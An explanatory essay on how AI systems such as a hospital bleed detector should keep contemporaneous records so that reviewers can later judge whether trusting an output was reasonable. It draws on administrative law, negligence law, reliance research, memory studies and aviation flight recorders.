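# Building AI systems so that later reviewers can judge whether trusting an output was reasonable

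## Why a later review needs records made at the time

AI systems now help people approve loans, triage patients and read medical scans. When someone acts on a wrong output and harm follows, a safety investigator, court, regulator or panel of colleagues may have to judge whether it was reasonable to trust that output. These reviewers usually work weeks or months later and already know the outcome. To judge fairly, they need records that the system and the organisation using it made at the time. Work on this problem comes from administrative law, digital forensics and patient safety as much as from computer science.

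In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system marks a CT scan of a patient's head "no bleed" at 02:10 and displays a score of 0.96 next to the words. Fifty seconds later, the radiologist on duty signs a report that also says there is no bleed. Eleven hours after that, a colleague finds a bleed. The vendor had updated the model nine days before the scan.

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm emergency hospital. A bleed was present in 176 of the scans. The best detector found 159 of them and the weakest 108, while the on-call radiologists, mostly residents, missed 24. Nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that the radiologists and all three detectors had called clear, so any bleed they all missed would not be counted in these figures.

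Acting on an AI output, wholly or in part, instead of on one's own independent finding is called reliance. Reliance is reasonable if what the person knew, or should have found out at the time, justified it, whatever happened afterwards. It isn't even certain that the radiologist relied on the system: she may have read the scan herself in those 50 seconds and made the same mistake. To get anywhere, a reviewer has to answer these questions:

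- What did the system put out? That means the words, the score, any marked images, and when they appeared.
- Which system was it, the model from before the update or the one after it, and with what settings?
- How reliable did the vendor and the hospital know it to be on scans like this one?
- What did the radiologist have on her screen, and what could she have checked in the time she had?
- What did she do before she signed?

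*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, drawn from clinical practice. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to go through a bad outcome step by step without assigning blame, and the paper adapts the format to errors that involve AI. It asks hospitals to preserve the input, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the model version, the interface and any logs. A missing log or an unknown version does not stop the review, but the reviewers note it as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness in the hospital's governance that needs correcting. Mui, Sittig and colleagues have so far tried the format on five illustrative cases, with two of the team as raters.

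### The parts of an AI system

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using examples. For a bleed detector, the examples are head scans labelled by experts. A version is one fixed set of weights. Further training produces another version, even if the product name on the screen stays the same.

Two versions of the same detector can perform very differently. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compares two prototype versions of one detector on the same 996 scans, 103 of which showed a bleed. The older version found 80 bleeds and raised 22 false alarms, while the newer one found 91 and raised 44. An update like the one in the CT case can therefore change how reliable the detector is both when it reports a bleed and when it reports none, and a radiologist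 who learned how far to trust the old version may not know about the change.

Published averages do not replace records made at the time either. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a pooled sensitivity (the share of bleeds detected) of about 90% for commercial detectors, but two of the three products in Stockholm found fewer than 65% of bleeds.

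Configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an output. In a bleed detector, it includes the steps that prepare the images and the threshold above which the software reports a bleed. Systems built on language models have more configuration. It includes the prompt, which is the text the model receives, often the operator's standing instructions combined with the user's question. Many of these systems also use retrieval, which means the software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. An agent is a system in which the model's outputs trigger actions, often many in a row, such as querying a patient's file or placing an order. The bleed detector uses neither a prompt nor retrieval, but an assistant that drafted the radiologist's report from earlier notes would use both.

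As a system runs, it adds time-stamped entries to a log file, and these make up the event record of its inputs, outputs and actions. This record may contain little about a missed bleed. The detector that Tombach and colleagues studied stops processing when it finds no suspected bleed, and returns a negative answer with an empty image mask. A reviewer therefore lacks the marked region that a false alarm would leave.

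### Reviewability

A decision process is reviewable if its records let an outsider examine how a decision was made. Cobbe, Lee and Singh developed this idea for automated decisions in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They count decisions that a human bases partly on an automated output as automated decisions, so the CT case is included.

Cobbe and colleagues took their approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts examine whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant, worked from accurate facts and actually made the decision. With a few exceptions, they do not judge whether the decision was right. An official may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely. There is no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the approach but not the legal standards,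 so their framework does not make a hospital answerable under administrative law. Still, the rule against handing over a decision fits the radiologist's case closely, since it raises the question of whether she took the output as advice or simply adopted it.

They see a decision as a process that starts long before anyone decides and continues afterwards, through commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. In the CT case, commissioning covers why the hospital wanted a detector and what it asked the vendor to supply. Model building covers whose scans trained the model and how the vendor tested it. Decision-making covers the deployment of the update, the output at 02:10, the signature and the treatment that followed or didn't. Investigation covers the inquiry and whatever the vendor discloses to it. A reviewer who had only the log from 02:10 might blame the radiologist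 for something a manager decided a year earlier, such as running the night shift without a second reader.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), later work from the same group, distinguishes two kinds of records. Records *from* a system show how it ran and how people used it, while records *about* it include test reports, risk assessments and training manuals. A reviewer needs both and should not substitute one for the other. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of use capture "what actually occurs", because daily practice drifts away from written procedure. The hospital's protocol may require radiologists to read the scan before opening the AI result, but that is no evidence that this radiologist did so at two in the morning.

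Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything. Large volumes of material can hide the few facts that matter, whether someone buries them on purpose or doesn't think about who will read the file. Indiscriminate recording also takes vast storage and puts patients' and employees' privacy at risk. Recording too little is dangerous too, because a partial record can lead reviewers to look for a fault in the wrong place. Their test is that information should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will receive the account.

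The framework is sound but general. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) notes that it leaves the format of the records to future work. Designers who use it must also guess, before anything has gone wrong, which facts a later reviewer will need.

Several neighbouring ideas overlap with reviewability, and each would give the reviewer of the CT case something different:

- Explainability aims to make a model's behaviour understandable. It might show which parts of the scan pushed the model towards "no bleed".
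- Auditing, in the sense used by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, examines a system before deployment. An auditor could have measured how many bleeds the updated model misses without ever hearing of this patient. (Cobbe and colleagues use the word more widely, for checks made afterwards too.)
- Live monitoring tracks performance while a system is in use. It might have shown misses rising in the nine days after the update, but as Mui and colleagues observe, aggregate figures rarely explain why a particular failure occurred.
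- Reproducibility is the ability to get the same result again. Running the same version and configuration on the same scan, which is called replay, would show whether "no bleed" recurs and nothing about what the radiologist did with it.

### The argument for recording at the time

The case for contemporaneous records, those made while the decision is happening or immediately after it, rests on three premises:

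1. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on what was available to the person when she relied.
2. Memory, and accounts that people put together later, are poor evidence of what was available.
3. Nobody can count on getting the missing evidence from the AI system afterwards, because it changes and may not repeat itself.

If all of these hold, someone has to capture the evidence at the time or do without it.

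Whether reliance was reasonable depends, by definition, on what was available at the time, and the law has long worked in a similar way. Brandes cites the rule in United States administrative law that a court judges an agency on "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action" and treats reasons supplied later with suspicion. Brandes argues that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

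Researchers have measured the accuracy of people's memory, though not that of radiologists using AI. *Perceived Versus Actual Time of Prehospital Intubation by Paramedics* (Shou, Levy and colleagues, 2024) compared paramedics' estimates of how long they had taken to place a breathing tube with video of the procedures. Across 112 intubations, the average estimate was 27.8 seconds, while the average time on video was 50.0 seconds. More experienced paramedics were not significantly less prone to large errors. Most of the patients were in cardiac arrest, and a radiologist on a night shift works under a different kind of pressure, so the size of the error may not carry over. But if a log showed that a radiologist spent 50 seconds on the scan, her honest recollection of "a couple of minutes" would be weak evidence against it.

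*Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* (Grundgeiger, Albert and colleagues, 2016) directly compared the two ways of recording. Senior anaesthesiologists led simulated resuscitations lasting about 17 minutes. Some logged events on a tablet as they worked, while others wrote everything up from memory as soon as the scenario ended. Times in the live records were off by a median of 38 seconds, and times in the later ones by 171 seconds. Both groups recorded the same median share of the key events, 83%, so relying on memory affected the timing much more than which events were recorded. Timing matters a great deal in the CT case because a reviewer needs to know whether the radiologist opened the images before or after the words "no bleed" appeared, and the two events are only seconds apart.

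Real reviews start later than that. In the British experiment *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, people answered questions about a seizure they had watched. They got 67.0% right immediately, 58.8% after two weeks and 53.4% after seven weeks. People who had answered the questions immediately scored 54.7% at follow-up, against 57.6% for those who had first recalled the event freely, so answering the questions early did not protect their memory. An interview with the radiologist on the day of the discovery would therefore be useful mainly because someone could keep the notes.

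Even an early interview comes too late for one thing. By 13:10 the radiologist may know that there was a bleed, and what people learn afterwards changes how sure they report having been. Research on eyewitnesses has found this repeatedly. According to *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, feedback given after an identification robustly alters witnesses' confidence, whether they picked the right person or the wrong one. (Reviewers who know the outcome have a related problem of their own.)

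A reviewer can't rely on going back to the system later, because vendors replace versions, a second run may not match the first, and much of the evidence disappears by itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this evidence by how quickly it disappears. The processors' working memory goes first, since new requests may overwrite it. Next is the complete input the software assembled, including the prompt and any retrieved documents, which is usually lost when the request ends unless something logs it. Logs survive if somebody had switched logging on. A document store also survives, but its contents change as staff add and remove files. The weights and training data last longest, but the developer normally holds them. A hospital may therefore lose the evidence it could have collected itself within moments, and it has to ask the vendor for the evidence that lasts.

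At 02:10 nobody knew that this scan would matter. The best detector in the Stockholm study returned 3,704 negative results, of which 17 were wrong, and a hospital that wanted records of those 17 would have had to make them for all 3,704. Recording therefore has to be routine and mostly automatic, which is also why Cobbe and colleagues' warning about volume applies.

The argument for making records at the time applies only to facts that would otherwise be lost. The CT images and the vendor contract will still be in the hospital's archive next year, so nobody needs to copy them when the decision is made, as long as the record refers to them. A record made at the time also avoids the errors of hindsight, but it can still be false. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% reported that their organisations record information automatically.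 But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described colleagues changing data in bulk to meet targets and changing it back after the audit.

### Would explaining the model be enough?

Someone might object that record-keeping doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that nobody can see how a model arrived at its output. On this view, if researchers could explain the model properly, a reviewer could use the explanation to judge whether trusting the output was reasonable.

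An explanation would help with part of the inquiry. If it showed that the model had responded to a streak of image noise instead of the bleed, the vendor would know what to repair. But most current methods work after the fact. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) says they identify which input features influenced a prediction without establishing whether the prediction was defensible by any explicit standard. The paper proposes a different kind of model, built from the start with structured reasoning that people can inspect.

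If such a model existed and the hospital had been using it, the reviewer would know why the system returned "no bleed" but not whether the radiologist had opened the images, whether anyone had told her about the update, or how many other patients were waiting. More generally, Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems with a decision often begin outside the model, in the purpose it serves, the assumptions of the people who deployed it or the way staff work with it. Courts review human officials' decisions without access to the workings of their brains, mostly by looking at what went into a decision and how the official handled it.

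An explanation produced later also depends on which model the investigator can still run. Unless someone recorded which version was live at 02:10 and kept a copy, the investigator may explain the wrong one. But an explanation the radiologist saw on her screen that night belongs in the record, like the 0.96, because it was part of what she had to go on.

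## When reliance on an AI output is reasonable

A reviewer who has every record from that night still needs a standard for judging whether the reliance was reasonable. The simplest standard is whether the AI was right, and much research on how people work with AI uses it. In these studies, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

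Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think it is wrong to judge reliance on an AI by its result, a standard they call outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person acts appropriately if she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise doesn't. Nobody can grade by outcome until the result is in, and a bad result doesn't mean the choice was bad, since someone who goes to the best doctor in the world can still be unlucky. Grading by outcome can also give opposite verdicts on the same decision. Suppose two people file identical loan applications, the AI predicts that both will repay, and the bank lends to both. If one defaults, then by this standard the bank relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, even though it had no way to tell them apart.

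In their most extreme example, a person who gets 60% of cases right on a task can consult an AI that gets 99.999% right. If she is unsure of an answer, she should obviously follow the AI. If we graded that decision by its outcome, we would count it as a mistake in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong.

Reasonable reliance, as defined for the CT case, is close to strategy-graded reliance, but it also takes into account what the person should have found out. A radiologist who ignored every notice from the vendor can't defend herself by saying she expected the detector to do well.

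What she could expect from the AI depends on which information she used. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. She might consider only the AI's past performance, or also the features of the case, as a photographer does when overriding automatic exposure in snow. She might also consider the AI's recommendation, because some systems are much more reliable when they give one answer than the other. Fok and Weld think the AI's explanation seldom adds much. The answer matters a great deal for a bleed detector. With the older prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested, more than a fifth of the alarms were false, but fewer than 3% of the negative results were wrong. A reviewer of the CT case therefore needs the error rate for "no bleed" results, because an average over all results would be misleading.

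Whether the reliance was reasonable and whether the output was right are separate facts, so they can combine in four ways:

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance was reasonable | The detector has a good record on such scans. The radiologist follows it, and the patient has no bleed. | The detector has the same good record and she follows it, but this is one of its rare misses. |
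| Reliance was unreasonable | She knows that the detector has been missing bleeds all week and follows it anyway. Luckily, the patient has none. | She knows that it has been missing bleeds all week and follows it anyway. It misses this one too. |

Reviewers mostly see cases in which the AI output was wrong, and they have to work out which of the people involved had good reason to trust it. People who trust an unreliable bleed detector and get lucky almost never face a review, because nobody investigates the case of a patient who had no bleed and went home.

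### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Grading by outcome also hides why people go wrong. Someone may follow an AI too often, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure these two errors separately. The method uses only cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's, because when they agree nobody can tell whose answer she took. Her reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which she goes with the AI.

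They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. If she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, she over-relies, and if less often, she under-relies. They then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. This splits the real person's shortfall in two:

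```
reliance loss       = (R − Rm) / Δ
discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ
```

R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rm is her score when she must rely on the AI as often as the real person does, and B is the real person's score. Δ is R minus the score of the better of two crude policies, always following the AI or always following the human.

Suppose a radiologist and a detector disagree on 100 scans. The detector is right on 70 and she is right on 30, and the images contain enough information to tell who is right on each scan. The ideal decision-maker gets all 100 right and always following the detector gets 70, so the difference, Δ, is 30. If the radiologist always follows the detector, she scores 70, and her whole shortfall is reliance loss, which is 30/30, or 1. A colleague with the same 100 disagreements follows the detector on 70 scans, which is the ideal number, but the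 detector is right on only 50 of those. She overrules it on the other 30 and is right on 10. She scores 60, with no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 40/30, or about 1.33. Her problem is that she can't tell the detector's good answers from its bad ones, so telling her to trust it less wouldn't help.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should not have.

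A reliance level can't show whether reliance was reasonable in a single case, because it is a share of many decisions. Calculating it requires a record of what the person thought before she saw the output. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the radiologist's first judgment differed from the detector's output. A hospital that recorded its radiologists' first impressions for a year could find out whether they defer too much or defer on the wrong scans.

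Researchers still score reliance by correctness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was correct on about 75% of the listings. They counted reliance as appropriate when the final decision was correct. By that measure, people who saw only the AI's overall verdict scored 61.8%, and those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, scored 66.9%. But as Mishra and colleagues note, the second group was no better at spotting bad advice. It followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, more than any group in the study.

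### When a check is worth making

Strategy-graded reliance doesn't quite fit the CT case either, because it covers only the choice between the AI's answer and the person's own. The radiologist could also have taken the AI's answer and checked it. The best detector in Stockholm missed fewer bleeds than the on-call radiologists did, but a radiologist who also reads the scan may catch some that the detector misses.

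A more useful question is whether a check was worth making. It was if

```
q × d × L > c
```

Here q is the chance that the output is wrong, given what the person knew or should have found out. If it is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, and L is the loss that catching it would prevent. Finally, c is the expected loss from checking itself. Checking changes the total expected loss from q × L to q × (1 − d) × L + c, where the first term covers errors the check misses. It therefore prevents an expected loss of q × d × L but adds c. Besides the radiologist's time, c includes delays for other patients and the risk that the radiologist will see a bleed that isn't there, as sometimes happens on a second look.

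In the CT case, suppose the check is a slow reading of all the images with the AI's answer hidden. If the burden of one slow reading is 1, assume the loss from a missed bleed is 1,000. Assume also that d, the chance that the check catches a bleed the detector missed, is 0.8. (The Stockholm radiologists found 86% of bleeds, but the ones that a detector misses may be harder for people too.) Suppose 1 in 1,000 "no bleed" results was wrong in the last validation report, which gives the results of testing the detector on scans with known diagnoses. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.8, which is less than its burden of 1, so skipping it is reasonable. At an error rate of 1 in 500, the check is worth 1.6, so skipping it is not reasonable. The break-even error rate is 1 in 800.

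These invented rates favor the detector. In Stockholm, about 1 in 218 of the best detector's negative results was wrong, and at that rate the check would be worth about 3.7. Read literally, the 0.96 on the radiologist's screen means a 4% chance of error, which would make the check worth 32. Whether anyone should read it literally depends on its calibration, which is how closely such scores match the proportion of outputs that prove right. If someone has measured the error rate of results with that score, the measured rate is the better guide.

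The outcome is weak evidence of whether the radiologist should have checked. At an error rate of 1 in 500, someone who skips the check still gets a correct result 499 times out of 500. A wrong output is twice as likely at that rate as at 1 in 1,000, so a missed bleed is some evidence that the detector had got worse, but it is no evidence of what anyone had told the radiologist.

### The radiologist and the hospital

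Now suppose the update had doubled the error rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the radiologist had no way of knowing. A check was worth making at the true rate, but not at the rate in the validation report. Her reliance was reasonable because the reported rate was the one she had.

A notice about the update could change this even if it gave no new error rate. If she thinks there is a chance p that the update has doubled the rate, her q becomes (1 + p)/1,000, and checking is worthwhile once p is above 1/4. An update can also reduce errors. The newer version that Tombach and colleagues tested missed about half as many bleeds as the older one. But a radiologist who knows that the model has changed can't assume the old error rate still applies.

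Suppose the hospital had not tested the update on its own scans before putting it into use nine days earlier. In making that decision, it had to consider every scan the new version would read. At the worse rate, each unchecked "no bleed" result saves one slow reading but carries an expected avoidable loss equal to 1.6 slow readings, which leaves the hospital 0.6 worse off. If the hospital expects 4,000 such results before the next update and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the rate has doubled, a test that would reveal the change is worth 0.1 × 4,000 × 0.6 = 240 slow readings. The test would need thousands of scans to tell a rate of 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000, but the hospital could run the new version on old scans whose diagnoses it already knows.

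Given the same one-in-ten chance, a radiologist who had heard about the update could still reasonably skip the check, since it would be worth only 0.88. The hospital could not reasonably skip a test that cost less than 240 readings. The radiologist and the hospital may have the same information and still owe different amounts of care, because the hospital spreads the cost of testing over thousands of patients.

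A review that starts with the person who signed the report can easily look no further. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin warns that the individual user can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. He would give separate duties to the organisation that deploys the AI, including training staff in how it fails and monitoring it once it is in use.

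English law already has a similar concept, non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by giving the task to someone else. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version has more than the draft on how these duties apply. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement does not bind courts.

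### The comparison with negligence law

The checking formula closely resembles one in American negligence law, which holds people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. The attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B < P × L. Hand held that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

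Hand's B corresponds to c, and his P to q. His formula has no d, but his judgment deals with the same point. He found that having the attendant aboard would not have kept the barge at the pier, because the men who checked the mooring lines would have ignored any protest from him. But the attendant would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs that had pumps, which would have saved the barge from sinking. The owner therefore had to bear a share of the loss from the sinking.

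The formula is an attempt to spell out the general standard of reasonable care. The law also has a narrower standard, justifiable reliance: someone who sues over a false statement generally has to show that she was justified in relying on it. This standard would fit a hospital's suit against the vendor over an out-of-date error rate, but it fits the patient's case poorly because he never relied on the detector. The British statement covers negligent misstatement as well as ordinary negligence, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*.

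In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that AI strains negligence law, which assumes that some level of care would have prevented the harm. Many AI systems exist to find patterns that people can't see. If such a system suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor hadn't considered, she has no principled way to decide whether to believe it. The usual legal tests of foreseeability are easily met, because anyone can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that a patient may suffer, but nobody can foresee which output will be wrong.

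Selbst concludes that the question becomes whether it was reasonable to use the AI at all. If it was, holding the user liable for an error that no human could detect is strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He doubts that courts would want this, but without it, injured people would regularly go uncompensated.

His argument is mostly about d in the checking formula. The formula still applies when nobody knows which output is wrong, because q is only a rate. The owner of the *Anna C* didn't know which day the barge would break loose either. But when no check can catch the error, d is close to zero and no check is worth making, however large q and L are. A large q is still a good reason not to use the system. Htin makes much the same point by arguing that the cost of checking approaches infinity when a clinician has to verify something that human eyes can't see.

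Most of this difficulty does not arise in the CT case. Selbst makes an exception for perceptual tasks, such as recognising a dog in a picture, because a person can see whether the machine is right. He treats most medical AI as trying to do more than doctors can, but radiologists were finding bleeds on head scans long before AI detectors existed, so they can check a detector's output by looking at the scan. They could not do this if the AI had predicted from a clean scan that the patient would have a bleed next month.

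Selbst also thinks ordinary negligence could apply again if people learn which kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong, because a user who ignores the pattern would then be at fault. He mentions clinicians at Duke's hospitals who developed this kind of expertise after working with a sepsis detector for some time. He doubts that this will happen widely without help, because companies keep failures secret, systems behave differently from site to site, and the technology changes before the law can adapt. An update nine days before the scan is a small example of the last problem. His suggested remedies include a public repository of failures.

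### Prices and professional custom

One objection to the checking formula is that nobody can put a value on the harm from a missed bleed. Hand himself came to distrust such calculations. In *Moisan v. Loftus et al*, a case about a truck that skidded on ice, Hand (1949) called attempts at them "illusory" because injuries can't be measured even approximately and statistics on their probability are never available. He thought the equation could at best help identify the factor that decides the case. The legal scholar Richard Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

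Hand's complaint about statistics applies less to AI, since a detector may read thousands of scans and people can count its errors. His complaint about injuries still holds, but the test requires only the ratio of the harm from a missed bleed to the harm from the delay a check causes. With d at 0.8 and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a check is worth making if a missed bleed is more than 1,250 times as bad as the delay. At an error rate of 1 in 500, the threshold is 625. The update mattered in the CT case only because the assumed ratio, 1,000, lies between these thresholds. Someone might well think a missed bleed is 5,000 times as bad as the delay. On that view, the radiologist should have checked at either error rate.

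Wright's deeper objection is that courts look at the parties' rights and their relationship, and very rarely decide cases by adding up everyone's costs and benefits. In the CT case, the hospital saves the cost of the check, while the patient suffers the loss and was never asked whether he accepted the trade. Failing the test should therefore count heavily against whoever skipped the check, but passing it is weaker evidence in her favour.

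The other objection is that professions set their standards by custom rather than calculation. Hand allowed for this when he said that custom might decide whether a barge's attendant had to be aboard at night. The objection is strong here because patients and colleagues expect a radiologist to look at the scans she signs for. If the log showed that she had never opened the images, few of them would care that the sum came to 0.8.

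Still, custom is no longer decisive in American medical law. The American Law Institute, whose restatements influence state courts, has moved away from strict reliance on custom and accepts that juries can sometimes override it. Under its 2024 restatement, the standard is what a reasonable physician would do, and customary practice informs the answer without determining it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. States are free to adopt this or not. The British statement also uses professional practice as a benchmark. It finds that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for not using it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

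A custom also takes time to form, so no profession has one for a nine-day-old model. If the night staff habitually trusted the detector, they formed that habit with the old version. A reviewer would want to know what colleagues normally did and whether that made sense given the error rate they knew of.

### What the record has to supply

Nobody on a night shift is going to write down values for q, d, L and c. The record has to contain facts from which a reviewer can estimate them later:

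| Quantity | What the record needs to show |
|---|---|
| q, the chance that the output was wrong | Which version ran, its latest known error rate for "no bleed" results on similar scans, and who had received that figure or any warning about it |
| d, the chance that a check would catch the error | Which images and tools the radiologist could open, and how often such a check finds what the detector missed |
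| L, the loss that a catch would prevent | What the staff knew about the patient at 02:10, and which treatment depended on the report |
| c, the cost of checking | How long a slow reading takes, and how many other patients were waiting |

The record may need more than one value of q. Suppose the vendor had emailed the hospital a warning about the higher error rate, but nobody in the IT department had read it. A reviewer would then need the 1 in 500 rate to judge the hospital and the 1 in 1,000 rate to judge the radiologist.

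## What the system should record: lessons from flight recorders

Most of these facts will be available later only if software records them at 02:10. Software already records a lot, but mainly for the programmers who maintain it. A debugging log, for example, is a running list of messages that helps them find faults. Each developer decides what to log, the messages change between releases, and a hospital may turn off everything except error messages. In the CT case, the log might contain the line "inference done in 3.8 s, exit code 0". A programmer can see from this that the detector ran, but the line gives a reviewer almost no help in judging whether it was reasonable to trust the output.

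An event record is for an outsider who has never seen the code. It has a fixed list of fields that mean the same thing for every scan, and the software fills them in whether or not anything went wrong. It also describes events in terms that people use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident with an AI agent should contain. It describes a "semantic gap" in many logs. A log may show that a user clicked on a certain region of a page, when what matters is that the region was the "approve" button. In the hospital, a useful entry would be "radiologist opened the images" rather than the coordinates of a mouse click.

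### How flight recorders work

Aviation has required records of this kind for decades. Large commercial aircraft in the United States must carry two recorders to help the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate accidents. According to NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the flight data recorder monitors altitude, airspeed, heading and other quantities, while the cockpit voice recorder picks up radio transmissions and sounds in the cockpit, including the pilots' voices and engine noise.

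Flight data recorders store quantities called parameters, and regulators set a minimum list of them. The first recorders, in 1958, covered little more than navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues note in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). These include autopilot settings, such as the heading and altitude the crew selected, so an investigator can compare what the pilots set the autopilot to do with what the aircraft did.

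A flight recorder samples each parameter at a fixed rate that depends on how fast the parameter changes. Once a second may be enough for altitude, but vertical acceleration needs several readings a second. The recorder misses anything that starts and ends between two readings. A bleed detector returns one output per scan, so the system can log each event as it happens. The radiologist's image viewer is more like an aircraft because its display keeps changing as she scrolls, and its designers would have to decide whether to log every image she passes or take a reading once a second.

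When their memory is full, both recorders replace the oldest data with the newest. A data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Voice recorders held only 30 minutes in 1966, and US rules later required two hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) phases in a 25-hour minimum for newly built aircraft.

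The NTSB had asked for this after a near miss in San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada Airbus was cleared to land on a runway but lined up with the parallel taxiway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the approach. The NTSB still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the crew had made decisions or what they thought they were looking at. It has counted at least 28 events since 2003 in which it lost a voice recording in this way.

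The two-hour loop worked better for crashes, because a crash cuts the power and stops the recorder. If the aircraft kept flying, the recorder taped over the evidence. Most AI errors are like the near miss in this respect. Nothing stopped the detector at 02:10, and it could have kept reading scans for the eleven hours before a colleague found the bleed. By then, a two-hour loop would have erased the record of the case.

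Longer recording is cheap if manufacturers build it in from the start. The FAA puts the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder in a new aircraft at no more than about $5,200. Replacing the recorders in the existing fleet would cost about $25,000 each, or some $580 million, and the FAA left this out of its rule. Congress has separately ordered operators of larger airliners to replace theirs by 2030. A hospital that wants its detector to keep a proper event record should likewise ask for one before it signs the contract.

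A flight recorder's memory sits in a casing designed to survive extreme conditions. Curtiss-Wright's *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023), a manufacturer's diagram, lists an impact of 3,400 g, a fire of 1,100°C for an hour and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. A hospital's records face more ordinary dangers, such as a routine clean-up that deletes them, an update that wipes the old log, or a person who edits them.

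Aviation rules also limit how recordings may be used. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a death in Arizona, opens with the rule that all the agency's inquiries are fact-finding, have "no adverse parties" and do not determine liability. A federal statute keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages. The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine pilots or take action against their licences.

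Many pilots still objected to the 25-hour rule. In comments on the rule, 37 people and organisations raised privacy concerns. Some expected crews to censor themselves in the cockpit, which could cause mishaps, and others pointed to countries that have used recordings in criminal cases. The FAA decided that the safety benefit outweighed these concerns, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder once the airline gets it back. Radiologists might have stronger grounds to object, because the same file could go both to a panel trying to prevent further missed bleeds and to a lawyer seeking damages for the one on file.

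### Recorders in cars and robots

Outside aviation, most recorders of this kind are in cars and lorries. A car's event data recorder may save as little as 30 seconds of data around a crash, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*. This is enough to show the car's speed and whether the driver braked.

With an automated car, an investigator also needs to know whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a separate data store that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These entries can show who had control at a given moment, but not what the driver or the system could detect. The hospital's equivalent would be an entry each time a person or a program changed the report's wording.

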